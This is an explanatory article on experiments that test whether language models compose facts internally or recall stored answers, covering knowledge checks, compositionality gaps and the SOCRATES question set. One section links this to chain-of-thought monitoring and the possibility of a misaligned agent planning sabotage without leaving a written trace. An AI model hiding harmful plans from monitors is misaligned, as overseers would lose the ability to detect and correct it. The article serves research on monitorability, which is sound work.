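# How experiments tell whether a language model composes facts or recalls a stored answer

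## What separates composing facts from recalling an answer

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Training on large amounts of text stores factual knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Current models can answer that Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics that year. They can also be asked a question that joins the two facts, such as "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the Summer Olympics were hosted in which country?" If a model writes out its steps, a reader can follow how it combines the facts, but a model that gives only the answer could have combined them internally, recalled an association it learned directly in training, or made a good guess. Researchers have designed many experiments to distinguish these possibilities, and their conclusions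 have varied with the experimental design.

### Facts, hops and notation

A single-hop fact is one stored relation between two entities, written r1(e1) = e2. Here r1 is the relation, e1 the entity it starts from and e2 the entity it leads to. An entity can be a person, a place, a year or a number. The first of the two facts above is

birth year(Scarlett Johansson) = 1984.

The second starts where the first ends, r2(e2) = e3:

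host country of the Summer Olympics(1984) = United States.

A two-hop question names a subject, the head entity e1, and asks for the result of applying two relations in turn, r2(r1(e1)) = e3. The first relation gives the bridge entity e2, here 1984, which the question leaves unstated. The second gives the correct answer, called the answer entity e3. A question with more links is a multi-hop question. A model performs latent composition when it combines facts internally, without writing the intermediate result.

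Counting hops takes some judgement, because the number depends on which facts the model has stored. The 1984 Games took place in Los Angeles, so a model that stores host cities but not host countries would need a third step, from Los Angeles to the United States. Other questions can take fewer hops than they seem to. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, gives the example of asking on what day of the month the 17th US president was born. This seems to need two hops, but writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as the "17th US president" that a model can treat the phrase almost as another name for him and look up only his birthday.

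### Answering without chain of thought

Chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning that a model writes out before answering. Once a model has written "Johansson was born in 1984", the bridge entity is part of the input it uses to compute the next tokens, so only a single-hop question remains.

Without CoT, the model can't write down the bridge entity and read it back. A typical language model is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below, so it has to look up the first fact at a lower layer than the second. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a model that stores the first fact around layer 20 and the second around layer 10. By the time such a model has retrieved the bridge entity, the computation has already passed the layers that store the second fact.

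"Without CoT" (or "no-CoT") means the model must answer immediately, and experimenters enforce this in different ways. Balesni and colleagues instructed their models to answer directly, with no text before or after the answer. Greenblatt used grading as well as instructions. A response had to begin with the answer, so one that led up to the right film title with a sentence was marked wrong. The rule restricts only the model's output. In some of these tests, the prompt continued after the question with the numbers from 1 to 300, irrelevant filler that gave the model more positions at which to compute. These answers still count as no-CoT because the filler contained no intermediate result.

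Many recent models reason in text before they reply, and some, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, offer no way to switch this off. To prevent Gemini from reasoning first, Greenblatt wrote the opening of its reply, capped the reply at 20 tokens and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning could still have gone undetected, because the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that relays them to many companies' models, and it might sometimes have failed to pass the reasoning text back. Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the Gemini scores at a bit under 10%, partly because Gemini stayed at or near chance on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped a great deal.

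Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, told two OpenAI models to give the final answer on the very first token, and checked that OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample. GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, still got some of the hardest questions wrong, which Subramani took as a further sign that it was not doing hidden reasoning. These checks are reasonable but indirect, since an outside experimenter sees only what the provider returns.

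### Six explanations of one correct answer

If a model immediately answers the Johansson question with "the United States", the answer is correct but doesn't show that the model composed facts. Johansson was born in New York, so a model could give the same answer by ignoring the Olympics and naming the country most closely tied to her. It could also ignore Johansson and name the United States because that country has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other.

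A correct answer of this kind has at least six possible explanations. In latent composition, the model retrieves 1984 from the name and then the host country from 1984. With a stored answer, the model doesn't need 1984 as a bridge. Perhaps some trivia page states that the United States hosted the Olympics in the year Johansson was born, and training on that page taught the model a direct link from e1 (Johansson) to e3 (the United States). A subject-answer shortcut doesn't require any page to state the fact. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" only need to co-occur, meaning that they appear in the same training documents, often enough for the model to associate them. In a relation-answer shortcut, the model gives an answer that is common for questions worded that way, whatever name they contain.

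A name in the question can also reveal the answer. The parent company of Air France has its headquarters in France, and a model can get that right by copying "France" from the question. Some clues are subtler, such as a surname ending in -nen, which suggests Finland. Finally, the model may have composed the facts in words rather than latently, either in text that the grader overlooked or in a hidden reasoning stage.

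These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the question or the model's knowledge. The experimenter can delete the subject, leaving "In the year ___ was born", or train the model further on invented facts that replace the real ones. The experimenter can also change the bridge, for instance by giving Johansson a birth year of 1988, so that the right answer becomes South Korea. Or the experimenter can test only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in the training text.

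| Explanation | Subject removed | Facts invented | Bridge changed | Subject and answer never co-occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent composition | Drops to guessing | Can be correct | Answer follows the new bridge | Can be correct |
| Stored answer | Drops to guessing | Drops to guessing | Old answer persists | Drops to guessing |
| Subject-answer shortcut | Drops to guessing | Drops to guessing | Old answer persists | Drops to guessing |
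| Relation-answer shortcut | Stays correct | Correct only as often as the common answer happens to be right | Old answer persists | Correct whenever the common answer is right |
| Match on part of a name | Drops to guessing | Drops to guessing, unless the invented names carry clues | Old answer persists | Can be correct |
| Written or hidden reasoning | Drops to guessing | Can be correct | Answer follows the new bridge | Can be correct |

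No single manipulation isolates latent composition. Deleting the subject exposes only relation-answer shortcuts. Restricting the test to subject-answer pairs that never appeared together in the training text removes stored answers and subject-answer shortcuts, provided the experimenter can search that text. Balesni and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from such filters because a full training corpus is hard to search. Even with the filter, a model can still guess a popular answer or infer the answer from a telling name. Changing the bridge separates recall from composition more clearly, but a model that reasons in hidden text would pass that test too, so every design also needs a check on the model's output.

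Invented facts rule out stored answers, since nobody had written the answer down before the experiment, but names can still contain clues. Balesni and colleagues illustrate their invented facts with a fictional person called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and with Finland as a country of birth. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could use it to answer a question about her country of birth without having learned the invented fact. The surname doesn't help with her favourite programming language, another relation they tested, so the weakness affects only some types of question.

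The rows of the table describe pure cases, but a real model may mix them. In a 2025 analysis cited by Balesni and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, computes two-hop answers internally. They found a two-hop pathway, from subject to bridge to answer, alongside shortcut pathways. Whether such a model composes or recalls has no single answer, and an experiment can at best estimate how much each pathway contributes.

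### Why a wrong answer is ambiguous too

A spurious success is a correct answer that the model reached without composing facts, which could easily happen with the Johansson question. Balesni and colleagues also describe the opposite error, a spurious failure, in which the model answers wrongly because of the experimental setup rather than an inability to compose.

A model that answers the Johansson question with "Japan" may lack her birth year, or it may have the year but not the host country. It may have both facts but never retrieve the year while processing the question. Or it may retrieve the year but not use it. Earlier studies of models' internal states found this last pattern, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes as a disconnect between forming a representation and reasoning with it. Composition failed only in the last two cases, but the experimenter can't distinguish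 them from the first two by the answer alone.

The test conditions can themselves cause failures. Greenblatt warns that writing the opening of Gemini's reply puts the model in a situation very unlike its training, which may lower its scores. Teaching invented facts carries a similar risk, because a short period of extra training may store facts differently from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. Balesni and colleagues found that models failed to compose two invented facts learned separately but could often compose an invented fact with a real one. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. The first result alone might have led them to conclude that language models cannot compose facts latently at all.

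Success therefore shows that a model can compose facts at least sometimes, provided the experiment controls for every rival explanation, while failure shows only that the model did not compose those facts under those conditions.

### What depends on the distinction

Much of the interest in latent composition comes from AI safety. Companies increasingly use models as agents for long tasks, and one way to supervise an agent is to have a second model check its written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it may be fragile, because it depends on models needing to write their reasoning down. A model that cannot chain even two trivia facts without writing should leave a written trace of any complicated harmful plan, but if it can chain several,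 there is less reason to expect its written reasoning to reveal such a plan.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses no-CoT capability as one of two proxies for how well a monitor can read a model through its CoT. The paper calls both proxies imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor in this way as developers build more intelligent systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports similar evidence from the institute's pre-release tests, which indicate that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

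It is debatable how much trivia questions reveal about this danger. An agent planning sabotage might find most of the relevant facts in its prompt (in-context facts) and rarely need to retrieve them from its weights (parametric facts). Balesni and colleagues raise this limitation themselves and suggest testing directly whether monitors catch agents that attempt harmful tasks. Greenblatt, replying to a reader who doubted the relevance of multi-hop questions, expected the prompt to lack the needed information at a misaligned model's best opportunities. But Greenblatt also expected that information to be much more closely connected than the unrelated facts in a typical multi-hop question, and so easier to combine.

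The distinction also matters for correcting facts in a model. Suppose a company appoints a new chief executive and a developer edits that one fact in the model's weights. If the model composes, its answer to "In which country was the company's chief executive born?" also changes. If it holds a separate stored answer, the old country remains, and the developer has to find and edit each such answer individually. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a 2024 study by Ju and colleagues that often traced failed edits to separately stored answers. Certain units inside the network, which the survey calls "shortcut neurons", linked the first entity in a chain directly to the last, so changing the facts in between did not change the answer.

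## Question sets that check the model knows each fact

A wrong answer to the two-hop question about Scarlett Johansson may only mean that the model doesn't know her birth year. Experimenters usually guard against this with knowledge control, which means testing the model on each fact separately, then scoring it only on chains (pairs of linked facts) where it knows both facts.

### The procedure

1. For each chain, the experimenter writes two single-hop questions, such as "In which year was Scarlett Johansson born?" and "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in 1984?", and the two-hop question that joins them.
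2. The model answers the two single-hop questions in separate prompts.
3. The experimenter discards the chain if either answer is wrong.
4. The model answers the two-hop question in a fresh prompt, without CoT, so that it can't simply read "1984" from its earlier answer.

Suppose a set contains 1,000 chains. A model knows both facts in 600 of them, and for those 600 it answers 150 two-hop questions correctly. Its raw success rate is 150 ÷ 600 = 25%. The compositionality gap is the share it gets wrong:

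compositionality gap = known chains with a wrong two-hop answer ÷ all known chains = 450 ÷ 600 = 75%.

Dividing the 150 correct answers by all 1,000 chains would give 15%, but that figure wouldn't separate missing knowledge from failed composition. The 400 discarded chains can still be informative. If the model answered 40 of their two-hop questions correctly without apparently knowing both facts, it probably guessed, used a shortcut or knew a fact that the single-hop test missed.

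### Compositional Celebrities and the first gap measurements

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap and a question set called Compositional Celebrities in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The set contains 8,693 questions of 17 types, according to *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024). In 14 of the types, the bridge entity is the country where a celebrity was born, and the question asks for something about that country, such as its calling code, its currency or its name in Estonian. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), which reuses these 14 types, counts 117 bridge countries. In the other three types, the bridge entity is the celebrity's birth year, and the question asks who won the Masters golf tournament, who won the Nobel Prize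 in Literature or who was US president that year.

Press and colleagues wanted combinations of facts that were unlikely to appear in training text. Many pages give a singer's birthplace and many give a country's calling code, but people have little reason to write down the calling code of a singer's birthplace. Press and colleagues didn't search any training text to check this assumption, and Yang and colleagues later found that most of the questions allowed shortcuts.

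Press and colleagues tested several sizes of model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The models regularly failed to answer two-hop questions whose separate facts they knew, and Press and colleagues reported that the share of these questions they failed did not shrink as the models got larger. If that share stays constant, a larger model answers more two-hop questions only because it knows more facts.

In newer models, the gap shrinks somewhat with size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested two families of open models on four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author and the capital of the country where a park lies. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to 39% at 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. The gains tapered off, and the gap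 did not shrink between Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion version.

The prompts may account for part of this gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the model ten input-output examples without describing the task. From ten book titles paired with years, for instance, the model had to infer that it should give the author's birth year. When the researchers added an instruction stating the task, a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster as model size increased, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it.

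### Comparing models that know different facts

Yang and colleagues measure success instead of failure, and they exclude two kinds of case before calculating the rate. A case is unusable if the model lists several candidate answers or writes the bridge entity before the answer. It is guessable if the model also gives the right answer when part of the question is missing. Their measure is

latent composability = remaining known chains with a correct two-hop answer ÷ all remaining known chains.

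If 50 of the 150 correct answers in the example above were guessable or unusable, latent composability would be 100 ÷ 550, or about 18%. Excluding those cases reduces both the numerator and the denominator, so the measure isn't simply 100% minus the gap.

Neither measure allows a fair comparison between models if each is scored on the chains it knows. If model A knows 200 easy chains, and model B knows the same 200 and 400 harder ones, model B is scored on a harder set.

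| Chains scored | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 easy chains, known to both | 100 correct (50%) | 140 correct (70%) |
| 400 harder chains, known only to B | Not scored | 40 correct (10%) |
| Each model's own known chains | 100 of 200 (50%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |

Model B composes better on every chain that allows a comparison, yet its overall score is lower because it knows more facts. Real question types differ in difficulty even more than this. The best models that Yang and colleagues tested had a latent composability above 80% when the bridge was a country and about 6% when it was a year, so knowing many birth years can lower a model's overall score.

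The same effect makes findings about scale harder to interpret. Larger models know more obscure facts, which add harder chains to their known sets, so the gap can stay flat even if composition improves. This weakens the evidence from the GPT-3 family, where a flat gap seems to suggest that scale doesn't help models compose.

Comparative latent composability corrects for this by scoring all models on the same chains. A chain counts only if every model in the comparison knows both facts and the case is neither guessable nor unusable for any of them. On this measure, Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, or 118 questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4 points, or 31 questions. The drawback is that the weakest model determines which chains remain. Each added model can shrink the shared set and change every model's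 score, so figures from comparisons of different sets of models aren't directly comparable.

### Errors in the knowledge check

The procedure treats one correct answer as proof that a model knows a fact, but a model may retrieve the fact under one wording and miss it under another. Suppose it retrieves each fact under 80% of wordings, and the two retrievals are independent. Even if it composed perfectly, it would correctly answer only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of newly worded two-hop questions, and the experimenter would report a gap of 36%. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the same wording across questions. For example, the phrase "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" appears in both the single-hop and two-hop questions.

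A stricter check is to test each fact several times. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, wrote 390 questions about the dates of historical events and asked the model for each underlying fact in four wordings. A question counted only if the model was right in all four wordings and also answered each sub-question correctly. This requirement of consistency across wordings removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed the sub-question check alone. Without the repeated wordings, measured failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model. These figures tell us more about the knowledge check than about latent composition, because the model was prompted to write one to four sentences of reasoning before answering, and most of the questions required it to compare several separate dates, with no bridge entity to find.

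Models still differed in how well they composed facts under the stricter check. Three models with nearly equal scores for stable knowledge (88–90%) failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that involved two events, though each percentage is based on only 17 to 25 questions.

A strict check can also reject facts that a model knows. Yu and colleagues found that base models, which have had no training in following instructions, passed the check on fewer than five questions at each level of difficulty. They attributed this to missing knowledge, but trouble with the required answer format seems a more likely cause, because Llama-3-8B scored 0% even on facts as familiar as the year the telephone was invented. A formatting problem would also explain why a Mistral base model passed both checks on 34 questions, each involving about four facts, after a short round of training that rewarded correct formatting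 as well as correct answers.

The wording of the two-hop question also affects the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered every single-hop question for 20 chains correctly. It answered 12 of the 20 two-hop questions correctly in one phrasing and 14 in another, for gaps of 40% and 30% respectively. A typical error among the models tested was to stop at the bridge, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A model that makes this error has apparently completed the first hop, but a right-or-wrong score doesn't show that.

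Scoring can also introduce errors. The strictest form of exact match accepts only text identical to the answer key, so it rejects "US" if the key has "United States". Yang and colleagues ignore capitals, accents and punctuation, and accept any listed alias that appears in the response. This avoids many false failures, but it would also accept a response that lists five countries if one of them is correct, which is one reason they need the "unusable" category. When Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent composition failures, they judged 70 (28%) to be scoring or formatting errors in which the model's reasoning was largely correct.

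A model can also pass the check by guessing. If it names the United States whenever it doesn't know a birthplace, it will seem to know where many American celebrities were born. When it later fails a two-hop question about one of them, the experimenter counts this as a failure to compose facts, even though the model never knew the first fact. Multiple-choice tests make this worse, since a model that picks at random among four options will be right about a quarter of the time.

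Checking that a model knows each fact favors questions about famous entities. Khandelwal and Pavlick started with well-known subjects, measuring popularity by votes on the film site IMDb and the number of linked pages on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Yang and colleagues dropped facts that none of their open models could answer, because these were either errors in the answer key or too obscure. Removing chains of facts that a particular model doesn't know narrows the selection further. The resulting scores describe how models combine well-known facts and may not hold for obscure ones.

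### Recent question sets

Checking that the model knows each fact is still standard practice. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, extended Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks to 26 datasets. They added unusual combinations, such as doubling an artist's birth year, or adding five to a number and asking whether the result is odd or even. In the cases where Llama-3.2-3B answered both single-hop questions correctly, it failed 78.4% of the two-hop questions. This rate mixes factual recall, translation, arithmetic and word manipulation, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model fails to chain two facts about the world.

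OmanicBench, a set of 967 four-hop questions, keeps questions even when a model knows only some of the facts in the chain. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) supplies a sub-question and an answer for every hop, and human annotators checked them. One question asks which political party was founded in the home country of the author of *Candida*, as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a three-member committee from seven people. The model has to identify Bernard Shaw and then Ireland, calculate that there are 35 possible committees, and arrive at Fine Gael, founded in 1933.

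Gu and colleagues group the four-hop questions by how many sub-questions a model gets wrong. When models got every sub-question right and answered directly, they got about 60% of the four-hop questions right, on average. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If the models guessed at random whenever they failed to work out the answer, they worked it out only about 47% of the time. CoT added 21.9 percentage points when the model had every sub-question right and nothing when it had three wrong. This is what one would expect if written reasoning helps a model combine facts but can't supply missing ones.

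The sub-questions also help show which facts the model lacks. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it got 85–87% of the sub-questions right at each of the first three hops but only 66% at the fourth, even though the test supplied the correct earlier answers. Many failures on the full questions may therefore come from a hard final fact. The answer format also affects the scores. With CoT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 55% to 73% on multiple choice but fell from 21% to 15% on exact match, which suggests that exact match was partly measuring how the model phrased its answers.

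### Stored answers pass the check

The single-hop questions don't show whether the model has stored the answer to the two-hop question, so a model that knows both facts and has memorised that answer passes every step of the procedure. All 150 correct answers in the worked example could be stored, in which case the true rate of composition would be 0% rather than 25%. The selection of famous entities worsens the problem, because people are more likely to have written down unusual combinations of facts about celebrities than about obscure people.

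To estimate how much this and other shortcuts matter, Yang and colleagues built a second question set with almost the same mix of question types as their main one, but checked only that the model knew both facts. Average scores were about three times higher than on the main set, which used all their controls. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from stored answers, because the full controls also remove guesses and other shortcuts. The full controls may also leave harder questions, since entities that never appear together in training text are probably less well known.

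Checking that the model knows each fact makes failures easier to interpret, because a missing fact can't explain them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models that could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday. In most of the training set-ups, though, they almost never correctly answered "What is the birthday of X's friend?" for people whose combined facts were kept out of training.

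## Removing questions whose subject and answer appear together in training text

If a model learned the answer to a two-hop question directly, some training text must have linked the subject to the answer, and that text would normally name both. An experimenter can therefore search the training text and discard every question whose subject and answer appear in the same document. Yang and colleagues used this search to build their main question set, SOCRATES (from "shortcut-free latent reasoning"). They released it in November 2024 and published the paper in July 2025.

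### Choosing facts that rarely meet

The facts in SOCRATES come from Wikidata, which stores each one as a subject, a relation and an object. Yang and colleagues joined pairs of facts in which the object of the first, called the bridge, is the subject of the second. They wanted facts that are well known separately but rarely appear together in text. Such pairs are easiest to find when there are many possible bridges and many subjects share each one, as with birth years. The answers must also be varied enough to make guessing hard, so a person's blood type would be a poor choice.

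Five rules then removed unsuitable combinations and facts:

1. The subject and answer already belong together. The creator of a novel's main character is the novel's author, whom almost any page about the novel names.
2. Another well-known relation links the subject to the answer. The Johansson question fails here, because the United States is also the country where she was born.
3. The subject's name gives away the bridge, as "University of Washington" does for the United States.
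4. The relation usually has several answers, as with a person's children.
5. The particular fact has more than one answer.

The second rule required a separate check for each type of question. If a question asks who won a Nobel Prize in the year a person was born, for example, the winner and the person must not share a country of birth or citizenship. For the third rule, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the case if either guessed correctly. Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, passes this test because neither model guessed Israel from her name. A stronger model might still pick up clues that these two missed, so the rule is less effective at ruling out guesses by GPT-4o than by those two.

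The researchers also avoided relations that change over time, such as a company's chief executive, because models with different training cut-off dates would have learned different answers. They wrote four phrasings for each relation, which gave 16 wordings for each type of two-hop question. Each question is an unfinished sentence, so a model without instruction training can continue it. Their method produced about 100,000 cases.

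### Searching a stand-in for closed training data

The next step was to remove every case whose subject and answer appeared together in the model's training data. Outsiders can't do this directly for models such as GPT-4o, because the training data is private. Even developers who publish their data rarely publish how they split it into sequences, the stretches of text that a model processes at once.

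Yang and colleagues instead searched a proxy corpus of public text that should resemble the private data. It combined six corpora with about 4.8 billion unique documents, most of them from Dolma, the corpus behind the open OLMo models. They discarded a case if any document contained both a name that Wikidata lists for the subject and a name it lists for the answer. They also required the subject and bridge to appear together at least once in Dolma, and likewise the bridge and answer, so that a model had some chance to learn each single-hop fact.

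About 32,000 cases remained after Yang and colleagues removed those whose subject and answer appeared together in training text. Questions involving birth years and founding years dominated the remaining cases, so the researchers kept only a sample of them. The final set has 7,232 cases of 17 types.

This method makes two approximations. It counts documents instead of training sequences, and it searches public text instead of the model's own.

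Searching by document instead of by training sequence seems fairly safe. A long document can be split over several sequences, so the model may never see two names from it together, and a document search will then discard a usable question. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared document and sequence counts for OLMo and found them very close, with document counts slightly higher. A document search can also miss names that appear together in a sequence if developers join documents end to end before cutting them up. But when names from unrelated pages land in one sequence this way, the text doesn't state a fact linking them.

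The second approximation is harder to check. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted how often the first and last entities of 3,000 chains appeared together in Wikipedia and in a sample of Dolma. The two sets of counts correlated at 0.74, so one large corpus is a reasonable guide to another. But a filter like the one behind SOCRATES depends on the pairs with a count of zero, and the correlation doesn't show how often a pair missing from one corpus is also missing from the other.

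Yang and colleagues tested their proxy with Google Search, which they estimate covers about 400 billion documents. They took the questions with a country as the bridge, where models scored highest, and removed any whose subject and answer appeared together in Google's results. Only five models still had at least 30 usable questions. Their scores fell by an average of 3% in relative terms, which would take a score of 80% to about 78%. If the high scores had come mainly from pages missing from the proxy, the fall would probably have been much larger. However, the samples were small, and the researchers did not check the other types of bridge.

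### An audit of Compositional Celebrities

Press and colleagues chose the questions in Compositional Celebrities because they seemed unlikely to appear in training text. Yang and colleagues tested that assumption by searching one version of Dolma for each question's subject and answer. For 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%), the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document.

| Question about a celebrity's birth country or birth year | Subject and answer found together |
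|---|---|
| Capital of the country | 100% |
| Rounded latitude of the country | 100% |
| Rounded longitude of the country | 100% |
| US president that year | 98.4% |
| Calling code of the country | 97.4% |
| Nobel laureate in literature that year | 87.6% |
| Name of the country in Estonian | 64.3% |
| Name of the country in Urdu | 20.5% |

The true figures may be higher, since the search covered only one corpus and didn't use every alias. On this evidence, earlier findings of latent composition based on Compositional Celebrities are uncertain, because a model could have answered most of the questions by association.

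Some of the matches the audit finds are probably coincidences, though. A rounded latitude is a short number, and a long page about a singer may contain the same number as a chart position or a date. Such a match would not help the model link the singer to a latitude. The results for Nobel laureates and capitals are more worrying because those names are distinctive, so a page that contains one is more likely to be about a related subject.

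### Scores on the filtered questions

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families on SOCRATES and scored each on latent composability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, scored highest.

| Bridge | Questions | Share of the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| University | 58 | 0.8% | Too few to judge | Too few to judge |
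| City | 33 | 0.5% | Too few to judge | Too few to judge |
| All | 7,232 | 100% | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores mostly reflect the number of year questions, so they are weaker evidence against latent composition than they appear. If half the questions had used countries and half years, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. The country score is also limited, because 123 of the 166 country questions ask for a national anthem. It shows that these models could get from a person or university to an anthem without writing down the country, but it is weaker evidence about other facts that depend on a country.

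With chain-of-thought (CoT), GPT-4o reached 92.8%, and the difference between year and country questions was much smaller. Models almost never failed with CoT on a question they had answered correctly without it. In 96% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures with CoT, it had written the wrong bridge entity. Missing facts therefore can't explain the low scores on year questions without CoT. Yang and colleagues also told Claude to think step by step internally and reminded it to use the subject's birth year, but this didn't help, and it scored 6.1%.

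Average scores rose threefold on the comparison set without shortcut controls, and every model scored higher there.

These results are for models from 2024. Greenblatt tested newer models in 2026 and found that they can chain two and even three facts without CoT.

### Following OLMo through its training

Yang and colleagues could search the actual training data of one model, OLMo 7B, instead of a proxy. The Allen Institute for AI had published the model's training sequences in order, along with 557 checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training. The researchers indexed every sequence and kept only the questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in the same sequence. They tested each checkpoint on the two single-hop facts and on the two-hop question.

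In 110 cases, the model knew each of the two facts at some point in training and never seemed to be guessing. It answered the two-hop question correctly at some checkpoint in 13 of these cases (11.8%). In 12 of the 13, it first did so after learning both single-hop facts. Composition would produce this order, since a model can't combine facts it doesn't have.

The order is only limited evidence of composition, because lucky answers would often show it too. If the model typically learned both facts in the first fifth of its training, a lucky answer at a random checkpoint would come after them about 80% of the time, so 10 or 11 of 13 lucky answers would show the same order. Yang and colleagues reduced the role of luck by dropping any question that seemed guessable at any checkpoint, but a model tested on a question 557 times still has many opportunities to get it right by chance. They considered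 the sample too small for quantitative analysis and presented the cases as examples. At most, the examples indicate that a fairly small model occasionally composed facts that it had never seen joined. The 97 failures are equally important evidence that it rarely did so.

### Side effects of the filter

The filter changes the mix of questions. Of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES, 4,484 (62%) ask who won a prize or tournament in the year a person was born. These pass the filter because a novelist and a chemistry laureate from the novelist's birth year seldom appear on the same page. The filter removes questions about a person's country because pages about people often mention their countries' capitals, currencies and leaders. The remaining questions therefore largely connect facts that share only a year, which people have little reason to do. A model might perform badly on these questions and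 still combine facts that are more naturally related.

Removing every question whose subject and answer share a document also removes many questions for which the model probably had no shortcut. Ju and colleagues found that in more than two thirds of their 3,000 chains, the first and last entities appeared together in Wikipedia. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times, so a model asked for the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive could easily answer without identifying the executive. But a country as prominent as the United States appears alongside a great many entities, and a shared page may not mention the relation in question.

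Ju and colleagues found that co-occurrence is associated with shortcuts on average. They identified the units in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that contributed most to its answers. When the first and last entities had appeared together more than ten times, the multi-hop question used 2.9% of the units that mattered for its single-hop parts, compared with 3.4% for rarer pairs. The researchers interpreted the lower overlap as a sign that the model was bypassing the separate facts. The difference is small and doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut on any particular question.

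It is also unclear how many shared documents a model needs before it forms an association. Merullo and colleagues studied when a model comes to represent a relation in a simple, regular form, such as one fixed calculation that leads from any country to its capital. In OLMo 7B, this happened consistently once the subjects and objects of a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. Models can learn individual facts from far fewer shared appearances. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia, and one with 1 billion parameters learned some facts whose subject and answer had shared only one to ten passages during a stretch of training. A limit of zero shared documents is therefore cautious. It removes many good questions, but any higher limit would let through some questions whose answers the model has stored.

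### Text that the search misses

A search for names misses text that refers to an entity in other ways. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that an article may call "the Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team". They used links and language-processing software to identify which entity each such phrase refers to throughout English Wikipedia. This found more relevant passages than a search for names did for 66–80% of the 1,000 entities they tested, depending on which name-search method they compared it with.

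Adding aliases, as Yang and colleagues did, made the searches worse in these tests because it brought in many false matches. When the searches also ignored capitalization, as few as 27% of the retrieved passages were about the entity. The alias lists behind SOCRATES have the same problem. Wikidata lists "Bear" as another name for the golfer Jack Nicklaus, so a search that ignores capitalization can count a page about a zoologist containing the word "bear" as mentioning both the zoologist and Nicklaus.

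False matches of this kind only remove questions unnecessarily, so they don't weaken the evidence from a correct answer on SOCRATES. Missed matches are the concern, because they leave in questions that the model may have seen answered. Gottesman and colleagues found that, for frequent facts, their model did somewhat better when a larger share of the passages named both entities outright. This limits the concern, since text that avoids the names may be less likely to teach the association.

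Paraphrase is a smaller problem here than for other methods of finding test questions in training data, because a reworded trivia answer normally keeps both names, so a search for the pair will still find it. Developers usually look for long runs of identical words. The developers of the open K2-Horizon models, for example, searched for sequences of eight tokens, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) acknowledges that this misses any reworded or translated test item. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for problems equivalent to those in two programming tests. They found at least one for every problem in one test and for 76% in the other, and no standard method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Translation is a bigger problem than paraphrase for the pair search, because SOCRATES uses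 English names and a page in Japanese or Arabic may write both names in another script.

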